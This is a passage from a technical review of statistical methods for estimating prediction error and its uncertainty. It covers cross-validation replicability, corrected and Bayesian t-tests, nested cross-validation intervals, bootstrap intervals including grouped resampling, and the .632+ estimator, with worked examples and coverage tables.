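They recommended about 15 splits. Going from 5 splits to 10 gave about half the gain in power that going from 5 to 25 did, and using more than 15 added little. This is because the variance of the mean levels off as splits are added. With ρ = 0.1, the variance formula gives 0.28V for 5 splits, 0.19V for 10, 0.16V for 15 and 0.14V for 25, and the variance cannot fall below 0.10V.

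### Whether a second analyst reaches the same verdict

Replicability is another reason, besides power, to use more splits. In *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, Bouckaert and Frank (2004) argued that a test should also give the same result when repeated on the same data with different random splits. They describe a test as having low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on the split. They measured the replicability of several popular tests, using standard learning algorithms and benchmark datasets.

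Replicability is the probability that two analysts who run the same test on the same dataset, each with independent random splits, reach the same verdict. If a random set of splits gives a significant result with probability r, replicability is r² + (1 − r)², which is 58% when r is 0.3 and 50% when r is 0.5. Analysts therefore disagree most often when the difference is near the limit of significance, where the result depends on the random splits.

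In the running example, using 15 random splits gives each analyst's estimate a split noise of 1.4 points, so the difference between two analysts' estimates has a standard deviation of about 2 points. That standard deviation falls to 0.8 points with 100 splits and 0.2 with 1,000. An analyst who stops at 15 because more splits add little power accepts a result that another analyst may fail to reproduce.

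Bouckaert later derived an unbiased estimator of replicability and found that replicability depends on both the splitting scheme and the choice of test. He advised against sign tests because they performed badly. A sign test counts how often each algorithm wins but ignores the size of the differences.

High replicability does not make a test valid. With 1,000 splits, nearly all analysts who ran the naive test on the same dataset would reach the same conclusion, yet the test would raise false alarms 85% of the time.

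Bouckaert also proposed calibrating the degrees of freedom of a test, because 100 overlapping scores carry only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. The experimenter simulates data on which two algorithms are equally good and lowers the degrees of freedom until the test's false-alarm rate matches the nominal rate.

Changing only the multiplier would be awkward. The naive standard error in the running example is 0.54 points, so the interval would need a multiplier of 6.8, which lies between the values for one and two degrees of freedom. If the effective number also replaces S in the standard error, a value of about eight gives the same standard error as Nadeau and Bengio's correction. Both methods depend on a value obtained elsewhere. The correction's value comes from a predictor that does not change with the training data. The calibrated value comes from simulations,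 whose algorithms and data may differ from the analyst's own.

### A Bayesian version of the corrected test

Corani and Benavoli's Bayesian correlated t-test uses the same correction but gives the probability that one algorithm is better than the other, whereas a significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the algorithms were equally good.

The Bayesian correlated t-test treats the S differences as jointly normal with an unknown mean, an unknown variance and a correlation fixed at n_test/n. With a standard uninformative prior, the posterior distribution of the mean difference is a t-distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. Its centre is the observed mean difference, and its scale is the corrected standard error, s√(1/S + n_test/n_train).

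Suppose that over 100 random splits, algorithm A is 2 percentage points more accurate than B on average, with a corrected standard error of 1 point. The corrected t-test gives a p-value of 0.048. The Bayesian version gives a probability of 97.6% that A is better, which is one minus half the p-value. The analyst can also decide that a difference of less than 1 point has no practical importance. The probability that the true difference is that small is about 16%, and the probability that A is better by more than 1 point is about 84%. A significance test cannot give these probabilities, and a non-significant result may mean either that the algorithms are equivalent or that there is too little data.

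These probabilities are accurate only if the fixed correlation, ρ, is accurate. The differences contain no information about ρ, for the same reason that no general unbiased variance estimator exists, so adding splits cannot correct a wrong value. If the true correlation were 0.17 instead of 0.10, the scale in this example would be 1.33 points instead of 1, and the probability that A is better would fall from 97.6% to about 93%.

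### From comparisons to intervals for one model

The naive formula that fails in these experiments also fails for intervals around a single model's accuracy, because repeated splits test the same observations repeatedly whether the analyst records an accuracy or a difference. A corrected test that works for differences is less certain to work for a single accuracy, because subtracting one algorithm's error from the other's removes anything that raises or lowers both. For example, an unlucky dataset may make two models worse by similar amounts, which shifts the accuracy of each but leaves their difference almost unchanged.

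In the two-class problem with 200 observations, the correlation for the difference in error between the tree and the linear classifier was between 0.090 and 0.111, so the assumed value of 0.100 is adequate. The correlation for the tree's own error was about 0.17, so with 100 random splits the corrected standard error would be about 25% too small, and a nominal 95% interval would cover expected risk about 86% of the time.

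Nadeau and Bengio also counted how often each method rejected the true error of a single algorithm, a rate equal to one minus the coverage of the matching interval. When they trained on half of the data and tested on a tenth, the corrected method rejected the true error of the tree significantly more often than the nominal 10%, as it did for the nearest-neighbour rule on the letters. When they tested on the whole other half, it rejected too rarely. The corrected intervals were therefore too narrow or too wide for the same learner, depending on the size of the test set.

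Bias in the centre of the interval also affects a comparison of two algorithms less than an estimate of one model's accuracy. Training on 450 patients instead of 500 makes both algorithms slightly worse, but most of that loss cancels in the difference if they learn at similar rates. Because these experiments define "equally good" by expected risk, a correct false-alarm rate does not establish how often an interval covers the risk of the particular model that a hospital installs.

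## Simulations with known error and nested cross-validation

Simulation lets a researcher check how often an interval covers a fitted model's true error, because that error can be calculated or closely estimated when the population is known. The researcher specifies the population, draws a dataset from it, fits the model, computes the interval and then works out the model's true error. If the true relationship is linear and the inputs are independent standard normal variables, for example, the true squared error of a linear regression is the noise variance plus the sum of the squared differences between the fitted and true coefficients. For most other models, the researcher estimates the true error by scoring the fitted model on a very large fresh sample. By repeating this for 1,000 datasets, the researcher can estimate a coverage near 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point.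 The result applies only to the population and model chosen.

### Where the naive interval fails and where it holds

Bates and colleagues first simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 90 observations, 1,000 features and a yes-or-no outcome that depended on only four of the features. Even a classifier that used the true coefficients would misclassify 20% of cases. They fitted a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty of fixed strength to each dataset and computed a nominal 90% interval from the pooled losses of ten-fold cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%.

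The naive formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A perfectly centred 90% interval that is too narrow by that factor has a coverage of only about 69%, which is enough to explain the whole coverage failure.

The naive intervals failed less often with fewer features. For an unpenalised logistic regression with 100 observations and 20 features, they covered the fitted model's true error 82% of the time when the best possible error rate was 33%, and 86% of the time when it was 23%. In the 23% case, the interval was too high in 11% of datasets and too low in 3%, because the cross-validation estimate averaged 30.4% while the fitted models' true error averaged 28.7%. Each cross-validated model had trained on 90 observations instead of 100, which raised the estimate, so some of the misses occurred because the intervals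 were centred too high.

In ordinary linear regression with 20 inputs, the naive interval's coverage was poor in small samples but acceptable from about 400 observations, which agrees with the large-sample theory. With ten observations per input, the interval missed about 15% of the time instead of 10%. The number of folds made little difference, although more folds helped somewhat in small samples. Bates and colleagues expect the naive interval to work better with more observations per input and stronger penalties, but they leave open exactly when it fails.

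### Why cross-validation barely tracks a fitted linear regression

Bates and colleagues prove that, in ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates expected risk better than it estimates the fitted model's own risk. They assume that the true relationship is linear, the noise is normal with constant variance, and the loss is squared error.

The proof shows that the true error of a fitted linear regression depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the predictions of the regression fitted to all the data. The estimate doesn't depend on the linear part of the outcomes because adding a linear function of the inputs to them shifts the coefficients of every regression fitted during cross-validation by that function's coefficients, which leaves the held-out errors unchanged.

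In the normal linear model, the residuals are independent of the fitted coefficients once the inputs are fixed. A dataset whose noise happens to produce unusually good coefficients is therefore no more likely than any other to produce a low cross-validation estimate. Bates and colleagues point out that if a second dataset had the same inputs but newly drawn outcomes, its cross-validation estimate would be as good a guide to the first model's error as the estimate from the first dataset.

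The inputs could still link the cross-validation estimate to the fitted model's risk, since some sets of inputs allow more precise coefficients than others. Bates and colleagues show that this link is weak when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of observations, n. The noise then contributes variance of order 1/n to the fitted model's risk, while the inputs contribute only order 1/n². With 100 observations and 20 inputs, the cross-validation estimate had a correlation below 1% with the fitted model's risk and 8.5% with the fold-average test error.

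Penalties weaken the result, and in simulations with ridge regression, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's risk rose to as much as 15% under strong penalties. For logistic regression, the correlation was small but larger than for least squares. The theorem extends to single data splits and to bootstrap estimates of error, because these also depend only on the residuals.

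### The identity behind nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues nevertheless designed their corrected interval to cover the fitted model's risk, because they found a way to estimate the squared error of cross-validation around that risk and know of no similar way for expected risk. In the linear model, an interval for the fitted model's risk has to be wider than one for expected risk, but it can still be constructed.

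Suppose the analyst sets one fold aside and cross-validates on the remaining data. Let C be the resulting error estimate, r the true risk of a model trained on all the remaining data, and h that model's average loss on the fold set aside. The analyst can observe C and h but not r. The gap between the two observed values is

C − h = (C − r) + (r − h).

The fold set aside played no part in computing C or training the model. Given the remaining data, h is therefore an unbiased estimate of r, and the product of the two terms on the right averages zero. Squaring both sides, averaging and rearranging gives

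average (C − r)² = average (C − h)² − average (h − r)².

The left side is the mean squared error of cross-validation, which is needed to construct the interval. The analyst can estimate both terms on the right, the squared gap directly from the data and the variance of h with the textbook formula for a separate test set.

### The algorithm

Many researchers use the term "nested cross-validation" for a way of tuning a model in an inner loop and testing it in an outer one. Here the inner loop repeats the accuracy estimate itself, to measure how far it tends to be from the truth. With K folds of m observations, the procedure is:

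1. Shuffle the data into K folds and hold out one of them.
2. Run cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds to get the error estimate C.
3. Train a model on all K − 1 folds and test it on the held-out fold. Record the average loss h and the sample variance s² of the m losses.
4. Compute (C − h)² − s²/m.
5. Repeat with each fold held out in turn, then reshuffle and start again. Bates and colleagues used 200 shuffles.
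6. Average all the values from step 4 and multiply by (K − 1)/K.

The result is

MSE = [(K − 1)/K] × average of [(C − h)² − s²/m],

and its square root replaces the naive standard error. Before rescaling, the average is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of (K − 1)-fold cross-validation on a dataset with one fold fewer. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method fits extra models and measures error around a fitted model's risk. The factor (K − 1)/K adjusts for the full sample size, on the assumption that squared error shrinks like 1/n, and the rescaled value is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

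Bates and colleagues also keep the standard error between the naive standard error, which would be right if the n losses were independent, and √K times that value, which would be right if the data contained only n/K independent losses.

The calculation also provides a correction for the centre of the interval. The inner models train on (K − 2)/K of the data, while ordinary cross-validation trains on (K − 1)/K. If C̄ is the average of all the inner estimates and ē is the ordinary cross-validation estimate, the difference C̄ − ē shows how much the error rises when one more fold is missing. Assuming that the excess error is proportional to one over the training size, the estimated bias of C̄ relative to a model trained on all the data is

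bias = [1 + (K − 2)/K] × (C̄ − ē).

The 95% interval for the error is then C̄ − bias ± 1.96 √MSE.

### A worked example

In the running example, one round holds out 50 of the 500 patients. Suppose that nine-fold cross-validation on the other 450 gives an error rate of 20.5%, and that the model trained on all 450 misclassifies 13 of the 50 held-out patients, or 26%. The squared gap is 0.055², or 0.0030. Subtracting the estimated variance of the held-out error rate, 0.0039, leaves −0.0009, which is this round's contribution to the average. The contribution can be negative, even though a squared error cannot, because a single round is noisy.

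Suppose the squared gap averages 0.0039 over all 2,000 rounds and the held-out variance averages 0.0032. The difference is 0.0007, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.00063. The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 from the naive formula. This standard error is within the permitted range of 1.8 to 5.7.

Suppose the inner estimates average 20.4% and ordinary ten-fold cross-validation gives 20.0%. The estimated bias is 1.8 × 0.4, or 0.72 points. Subtracting it from 20.4% gives a corrected error rate of 19.7%, which is the centre of the interval. The corresponding interval for accuracy runs from 75.4% to 85.2%, compared with 76.5% to 83.5% for the naive interval. For classification, Bates and colleagues construct the interval for the arcsine of the square root of the error rate and convert it back, because the variance on that scale barely depends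 on the error rate. In this example, that would lower both ends of the accuracy interval by about 0.2 points.

### The cost in model fits

Some fits can be used twice, since a model trained without folds 3 and 7 is needed both when fold 3 is held out and when fold 7 is. One shuffle therefore requires one fit for each of the K folds and one for each pair of folds. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, give the total for L shuffles as LK(K + 1)/2. With 200 shuffles, this is 3,000 fits for five folds and 11,000 for ten, the latter about a thousand times as many as one run of ordinary ten-fold cross-validation.

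This is practical for small regressions. Bates and colleagues needed between 6 and 46 seconds per dataset in their simulations. For a model that takes one minute to train, 11,000 fits would take more than a week on one processor, although the shuffles can run in parallel.

Cao and Stringer removed the need for refitting in one family of models, which includes ridge regression and smoothing splines. In these models, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and the weights form a matrix H. If y and ŷ are the outcomes and the full model's predictions for a group of observations, and H_g is the part of H for that group, then the errors the model would make on the group if it had trained without it are

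(I − H_g)⁻¹(y − ŷ),

where I is the identity matrix. Nested cross-validation needs these errors only for single folds and pairs of folds, so one fit to the full data supplies everything. The saving is largest with many folds. If the number of folds grows in proportion to n, the amount of computation falls by a factor of order n, but with a fixed number of folds it remains of the same order as refitting.

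Their formula applies to squared error, so it doesn't help with classification accuracy. Cao and Stringer used it to examine the choice of penalty in a regression on 100 observed curves. The estimated error barely changed across the smaller penalties and its intervals were wide, so the lowest estimate was weak evidence that its penalty was best. Without the formula, an analyst would have to repeat the thousands of fits for every penalty.

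### How often nested intervals covered the true error

The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the fitted model's risk, calculated from the miss rates that Bates and colleagues report. Both kinds of interval use ten folds.

| Model and data | Naive coverage | Nested coverage | Nested width relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 100 observations, 20 features, best error 33% | 82% | 92% | 1.23 |
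| Logistic, 100 observations, 20 features, best error 23% | 86% | 95% | 1.47 |
| Lasso logistic, 90 observations, 1,000 features | 72% | 87% | 1.53 |
| Same, neighbouring features correlated | 70% | 87% | 1.80 |
| Lasso logistic, 200 observations, 1,000 features | 79% | 92% | 1.66 |
| Lasso linear, 50 observations, 500 features | 78% | 88% | 1.27 |
| Lasso linear, 100 observations, 500 features | 73% | 95% | 1.89 |

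Nested coverage ranged from 87% to 95% and was closer to 90% than naive coverage was in every row except the second, where it was too high. In ordinary linear regression with 20 inputs, nested coverage was good at every sample size, though somewhat too high in the smallest samples. Coverage of expected risk was within three points of the values in the table, except for the Lasso with 50 observations, where it was six points higher for both methods.

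A single 80/20 split gave wider intervals and worse coverage. Bates and colleagues trained a model on 80% of the data, tested it on the other 20% and then refitted it on all the data. In the settings in the table, the intervals were at least 2.2 times as wide as the naive ones but covered the final model's risk only 78% to 87% of the time. In the version published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Bates and colleagues advise against this refitting because the interval is valid only for the model that was tested.

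They also tried Austern and Zhou's replace-one estimator on the linear regressions with 20 inputs. With 200 observations, its intervals were about twice as wide as the nested cross-validation intervals, which already had correct coverage. With 800 observations, the replace-one intervals were no longer much too wide.

### Extension to survival models

*Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation* (Sun and Tibshirani, 2022) adapts the method to the Cox model, which predicts how soon an event such as death will occur. Some patients leave a study before the event, so their event times are unknown and ordinary error measures don't apply. Sun and Tibshirani instead use the concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event first. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to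 a perfect ranking.

The C-index is defined for a set of patients rather than for each patient, so there are no individual losses from which to compute s²/m. Sun and Tibshirani kept the algorithm's other steps but replaced this term with an infinitesimal jackknife estimate, which measures how the index responds to a very small change in each patient's weight.

| Data | Naive coverage | Nested coverage |
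|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no censoring, 100 patients, 10 features | 78% | 93% |
| Simulated, no censoring, 100 patients, 150 features | 64% | 87% |
| Simulated, exponential survival times, 1,000 patients, 10 features | 86% | 91% |
| Simulated, exponential survival times, 200 patients, 250 features | 70% | 94% |
| Simulated, Weibull survival times, 1,000 patients, 10 features | 80% | 89% |
| Simulated, Weibull survival times, 200 patients, 250 features | 76% | 90% |
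| Colon cancer trial, 11 features | 83% | 90% |
| Cancer gene expression, 150 patients, 180 features | 79% | 89% |

The nominal coverage is again 90%. For the two real datasets, Sun and Tibshirani built each interval from a random subset of patients and used the remaining patients to measure the C-index. The coverage estimates in some rows are imprecise. Those in the second row, for example, come from only 100 simulated datasets and could easily be off by six points or more.

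The naive intervals' low coverage may come partly from using a multiplier from the normal distribution with few fold scores, rather than from dependence between folds. Sun and Tibshirani describe the naive variance as an estimate from the K fold scores. If they used a normal multiplier with ten scores, coverage would be only about 87% even with independent folds. That could explain the 86% coverage with 1,000 patients and exponential survival times, but not the much lower coverage with more features than patients.

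### Objections to nested cross-validation

No one has proved that nested intervals have correct coverage, even in large samples. The identity shows that the average in step 6 is an unbiased estimate of a squared error, but coverage also depends on how much that estimate varies and on whether the cross-validation error is roughly normal. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues don't think a method should be rejected for lacking a proof, since a large-sample result may have little relevance to small datasets.

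The estimate can also be negative, because it is a small difference between two larger averages. In the running example, it is 0.0039 minus 0.0032, or 0.0007. With only one shuffle, the average of ten squared gaps would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.0018, and the estimated squared error would be negative about 40% of the time. Averaging over 200 shuffles reduces this noise to about 0.0001, which is why the method needs so many. If the estimate is still negative, the lower limit sets the standard error to the naive one, so the interval may be too narrow with no sign of a problem.

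The nested interval also has a limitation when the target is expected risk rather than the fitted model's risk. In large samples with negligible joint effects, the naive formula is already right for the fitted model's risk, so the nested interval should become about as narrow as the naive one. It therefore leaves out the refitting variance that an interval for expected risk needs. Coverage was similar for the two targets in the simulations, but these included only a few models.

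Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that the original comparison was restricted to linear models. Its simulations and tests on real data all used linear or logistic regression, with or without a penalty. The Cox model also ranks patients by a weighted sum of their features. These experiments provide no evidence about trees or neural networks. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues later included the method in a benchmark with more flexible learners.

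### Estimating the error of one specified model

An analyst who is willing to use a model trained on only part of the data can estimate its error more directly. In *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) consider an analyst who randomly splits the data once, trains a model on the first part and recommends that model to others. Testing it on the second part gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of its error. Averaging the test errors from many other random splits gives a steadier estimate, but it estimates the average error of many models rather than that of the recommended model.

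Pan and colleagues combine the two. They assume that the true errors of the models from different splits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The average over all splits, μ̂, estimates the mean. The differences between split scores provide an estimate of τ², after subtracting the part due to finite test sets and allowing for test cases that two splits share. If h₀ is the recommended model's test error and v₀ is the estimated variance of h₀, the combined estimate is

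(h₀/v₀ + μ̂/τ²) / (1/v₀ + 1/τ²).

Suppose the recommended model trained on 450 patients and misclassified 26% of the other 50, while the average error over all splits is 20%. If the true errors of such models have a standard deviation of 2 points, the model's own test result gets about 9% of the weight and the combined estimate is 20.6%. If the 26% came from 250 test patients, with the same standard deviation of true errors, its weight would be about a third. Pan and colleagues also developed a fully Bayesian version, which also gives an interval and performed about equally well.

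In their simulations with 150 observations and 50 features, cross-validation estimates were more accurate than single-split estimates when the test part was small, and less accurate when it was large. The combined estimates were about as accurate as the better of the two, or more accurate, at every split size, so an analyst doesn't have to know in advance which to trust.

Pan and colleagues tested the Bayesian method on bicycle rental data, using a random forest to predict hourly rentals. They trained the forest on 80 observations and tested it on 220, and its true mean squared error was 17,665. The single-split and cross-validation estimates of that error had average absolute errors of 2,050 and 2,040. The Bayesian estimate had an average absolute error of 1,925, a modest improvement of about 6% over cross-validation.

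Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was 89% to 95% for squared error in the simulations, 85% to 93% for AUC, and 93% to 96% for the rental data. Pan and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap calibration might correct the shortfall. The simpler version can also produce a negative estimate of τ². In that case, they recommend adding more splits or setting τ² to zero, which turns the combined estimate into the ordinary cross-validation average.

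## How bootstrap intervals are built and how often they cover

A bootstrap resample imitates a new dataset, so an analyst can repeat a calculation on many resamples to see how much the result varies, without a formula for the correlation between folds. The interval reflects only the variation that affects the repeated calculation, and "bootstrap interval" can refer to any of three calculations. A test-set bootstrap resamples a finished model's test cases without refitting the model. An out-of-bag bootstrap refits the model once on each resample and scores the observations left out. A full bootstrap repeats the whole validation procedure on each resample, which requires 10,000 model fits for ten-fold cross-validation with 1,000 resamples.

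### Resampling the test cases of a finished model

Suppose a hospital tests a finished model on 50 new patients and the model classifies 40 of them correctly. An analyst draws 50 patients from this group with replacement, computes the accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled accuracies, here from 68% to 90%. The basic interval reflects these limits around the original estimate of 80%, which gives 70% to 92%.

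*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, an online course text, gives three reasons why these simple intervals lose coverage: the resampled values may be skewed, the estimate may be biased, and its standard error may depend on the true value. A bias-corrected interval adjusts for bias by using different percentiles. JMP's *Bias-Corrected Percentile Intervals* explains that the calculation starts from the share of resamples whose estimate is at or below the original one. If that share is 50%, the percentiles stay the same. If it is 60%, the corresponding normal value is z₀ = 0.253, and the limits move to the 7.3rd and 99.3rd percentiles, which correspond to normal values of 2z₀ − 1.96 and 2z₀ + 1.96. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval also allows for a standard error that changes with the true value, as it does for accuracies near 100%.

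None of these intervals account for the variation from retraining, because the model is the same in every resample. With separate test data, they therefore suit the risk of the fitted model but not expected risk. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and notes that a learning procedure's performance also varies with the random seed and the tuning.

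Resampling the pooled predictions from cross-validation omits the same covariances as the pooled naive standard error. If the analyst in the running example resamples the 500 held-out predictions without refitting any model, the bootstrap standard error is √(0.16/500), or 1.79 percentage points, the same as the naive one.

### Small test sets

Percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples, even for an average of normally distributed scores. The spread of the resampled averages corresponds to a variance with n in the denominator instead of n − 1, and the percentiles, unlike the t-distribution, don't account for the uncertainty from estimating that variance with few cases. With ten test cases, the interval is about 18% narrower than the t-interval and covers its target about 90% of the time. Coverage is about 93% with 20 cases, and the shortfall is small with 50.

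Accuracies near 100% cause a worse problem. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 36% chance of classifying all of 20 test cases correctly. Every resample is then also 100% accurate, so the interval shrinks to a single point and misses the true accuracy. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 64%, however many resamples the analyst draws, and bias correction doesn't help because all the percentiles are equal. André and colleagues call these single-point intervals misleading because they hide the uncertainty about cases that the sample lacks. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20.

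The test set size needed for reliable intervals depends on the performance metric. André and colleagues ran 19 trained models on each of 12 tasks in medical image classification and 12 in segmentation, where a model outlines a structure such as a tumour. They measured the coverage and width of several kinds of interval for 14 metrics, using simulations based on real datasets instead of assumed distributions. The required size ranged from a few dozen cases to several thousand.

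One reason for this wide range is how a metric combines classes. A micro average pools all cases, while a macro average weights each class's metric equally. André and colleagues found that intervals for macro averages need more observations. Suppose a test set of 500 has 245 cases in each of two classes and ten in a third, and the model is 80% accurate in every class. The standard error is 1.8 points for the micro average and 4.4 points for the macro average. More than 90% of the macro average's variance comes from the ten rare cases, so its percentile interval has the weaknesses of an interval based on ten observations.

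### Patients and question groups

Test cases often come in groups, such as several images of one patient. If the analyst resamples the images one by one, the bootstrap wrongly treats them as independent, as the naive formula does. The remedy is to resample patients and include all the images of each patient drawn.

Suppose the 500 test cases are ten images from each of 50 patients, and the scores of two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the measured accuracy is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be with independent images. The true standard error is 3.4 points instead of 1.8, and a nominal 95% interval from resampling images covers the model's accuracy only about 69% of the time. Resampling whole patients gives an interval of about ±6.7 points. The effective sample size for this bootstrap is the number of patients, so a test set with 500 images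 of ten patients would again produce intervals that are too narrow.

*Curation accuracy of model organism databases* used this method to estimate how often two gene databases record a fact wrongly. Some genes had several checked facts in the validation data. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap samples was built by drawing genes with replacement, adding all of a gene's checked facts each time it was drawn, until the sample was as large as the validation data. For one database, the standard error was 0.78 percentage points and the 95% interval for the error rate ran from 0.36% to 3.64%.

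Benchmarks for language models have the same structure when several questions refer to one passage. With ten questions about each of 50 passages and a correlation of 0.3 between scores within a passage, the factor is again 3.7. Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Suppose a model answers each of 500 questions ten times and is right 80% of the time on average, but its chance of answering correctly varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. Resampling the 5,000 answers individually gives a standard error of 0.57 points, while resampling questions with all their answers gives 1.39. The interval from individual answers would cover the model's accuracy on new questions of the same kind only about 57% of the time.

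Choosing the best of several models on the same test set shifts the centre of the interval, whereas groups affect its width. Rink, in *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance*, proposes a lower confidence limit that allows for the number of models compared. It uses bootstrap tilting, which reweights the test cases towards worse performance until a result as good as the observed one would be just too unlikely. Rink proves that the limit has correct coverage in large samples and reports reliable coverage in simulations with Lasso and random forest classifiers. Nested cross-validation and a bootstrap correction of cross-validation sometimes failed to track the performance of the selected model.

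### Out-of-bag scores and their spread

Dividing the standard deviation of 1,000 out-of-bag accuracies by √1,000 greatly understates the standard error of their average. Using the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those accuracies as an interval is also wrong, because the percentiles describe how much accuracy varies between resamples of a fixed dataset, while the error of the average comes mainly from which patients entered the dataset.

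O'Connell and Speiser's first-order formulas, which split the variance into validation influences (σ_V²), training influences (σ_T²) and their covariance (γ₀), make the comparison exact:

variance among single out-of-bag scores ≈ (1.72σ_V² + σ_T² − 2γ₀)/n

variance of their average over datasets ≈ (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀)/n.

If the training terms are zero, the spread is 31% larger than the standard error, or 2.3 points instead of 1.8 in the running example. The spread matches the standard error only if γ₀ happens to equal 0.18σ_V², and it is too small if γ₀ is larger.

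### The .632+ estimator

Out-of-bag error is also pessimistic, because each model trains on only about 63% of the distinct observations. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, corrected it by mixing in the training error, which is optimistic. They first average the losses on each observation over the models whose resamples omitted it, and then average over observations. They call the result the leave-one-out bootstrap. Let B be this error and A the error of the final model on its own training data. Efron's earlier .632 estimator is

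0.368A + 0.632B.

The .632 estimator's weights work badly for models that memorise. If the labels are fair coin flips, every classifier has a true error of 50%. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier has a training error of zero, because each training case is its own nearest neighbour, so the estimator averages only 31.6%.

The .632+ estimator gives B more weight when the model overfits. It compares the gap between A and B with the largest gap one would expect if the features carried no information. Let N be the error rate if predictions and labels were unrelated. If a share p of the labels and a share q of the predictions are positive, N = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The estimator is then

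R = (B − A)/(N − A)

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R)

estimate = (1 − w)A + wB.

The weights are those of the .632 estimator when there is no overfitting (R = 0), and the estimate equals B when overfitting is complete (R = 1).

Suppose a model in the running example has a training error of 12% and an out-of-bag error of 24%, and that 40% of the labels and 40% of the predictions are positive. N is 48%, so R is 0.33 and w is 0.72. The .632+ estimate is 20.6%, compared with 19.6% from the .632 estimator.

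Efron and Tibshirani tested the estimator in 24 experiments with small training sets, mostly of 14 to 100 observations. In the median experiment, its typical error in estimating the fitted model's risk was 78% of leave-one-out cross-validation's. Part of the improvement came from capping B at N, which helped most in seven experiments where the features were useless and the true error was 50%.

### A standard error from each observation's influence

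Efron and Tibshirani also obtained a standard error for the leave-one-out bootstrap from the same model fits. Their method is based on how much the estimate would change if one observation received slightly more weight. Each observation appears several times in some resamples and not at all in others, so the resamples contain information about its effect in both training and testing.

Let E_i be the average out-of-bag loss on observation i. Let C_i be the covariance, across resamples, between the number of copies of observation i and the resample's total out-of-bag loss divided by n. The influence of observation i is

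D_i = [2 + 1/(n − 1)](E_i − B)/n + e_n C_i,

where e_n = (1 − 1/n)⁻ⁿ, or about 2.72. The standard error is √(ΣD_i²).

The factor of about 2 in the first term offsets a negative part of C_i, which arises because an observation adds nothing to the out-of-bag loss of a resample that contains it. For a rule that ignores its training data, this part cancels half of the first term and leaves (E_i − B)/n, the naive formula for independent losses. For a model that learns, the rest of C_i measures how observation i affects the fitted models, so the method includes the variance from refitting that the naive formula omits. Efron and Tibshirani report that the method usually gives a larger standard error than the naive formula.

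They illustrated the method on one simulated dataset of 20 observations with a linear discriminant classifier. The standard error estimated from 1,000 resamples was 0.100, close to the true standard deviation of 0.110. The first 50 resamples gave 0.187, so enough resamples to estimate the error can be too few to estimate its standard error. A correction for using few resamples reduced the 0.187 to 0.161, and the first 100 resamples gave a corrected value of 0.115.

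The influence formula requires an estimate that changes smoothly with the weights of the observations, so it does not apply directly to cross-validation or to the .632+ estimator. For .632+, Efron and Tibshirani suggest multiplying the standard error by the ratio of the .632+ estimate to B, which is 20.6/24 = 0.86 in the example above. The influence formula also works for the difference in loss between two algorithms. Efron and Tibshirani did not measure the coverage of the resulting intervals, and one dataset of 20 observations is weak evidence about coverage. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that there are even fewer results on the distribution of error estimates for the bootstrap than for cross-validation.

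### Copies in both the training and test folds

A bootstrap sample contains copies of some observations, and ordinary cross-validation treats these copies as different observations. This is a problem for repeating the whole validation procedure on each resample, which otherwise seems the most faithful way to imitate new data because it should capture the variation from both testing and refitting.

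An entry in a bootstrap sample has one other copy on average. When the analyst splits the sample into ten random folds, each other copy of a test entry has about a 90% chance of being in the training folds, so about 59% of test entries have at least one copy in the training data. The share is 55% with five folds and 63% with leave-one-out. New data would rarely contain an exact copy of a training case.

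*Construction and optimization of gene expression signatures for prediction of survival* used this design on 209 patients. It drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, split each into five new random folds and ran a full cross-validation on it. The stated purpose was to predict how performance would vary in entirely new data. But with random folds, more than half of the test entries would have a copy in the training folds.

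Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating misclassification error*, measured the resulting bias. They simulated 1,000 datasets in each of several settings and fitted a quadratic discriminant classifier, which estimates a separate mean and covariance for each class. They also drew repeated samples of 50 from a study of 295 breast cancer patients and used five genes to predict prognosis. The table shows average error rates for some of the harder simulated problems and for the patient data.

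| Data | True error | Ordinary ten-fold | Ten-fold on bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, 50 observations | 30.9% | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| Five features, 50 observations | 38.3% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Five features, 100 observations | 35.4% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Five genes, 50 patients | 23.6% | 24.5% | 17.7% |

With five features and 50 observations, the estimated error is about 11 points too low. Ounpraseuth and colleagues attribute this bias to test cases that also appear in the training set. With one feature, the classifier has too few parameters to fit individual cases, and the repeated cases cause no visible bias.

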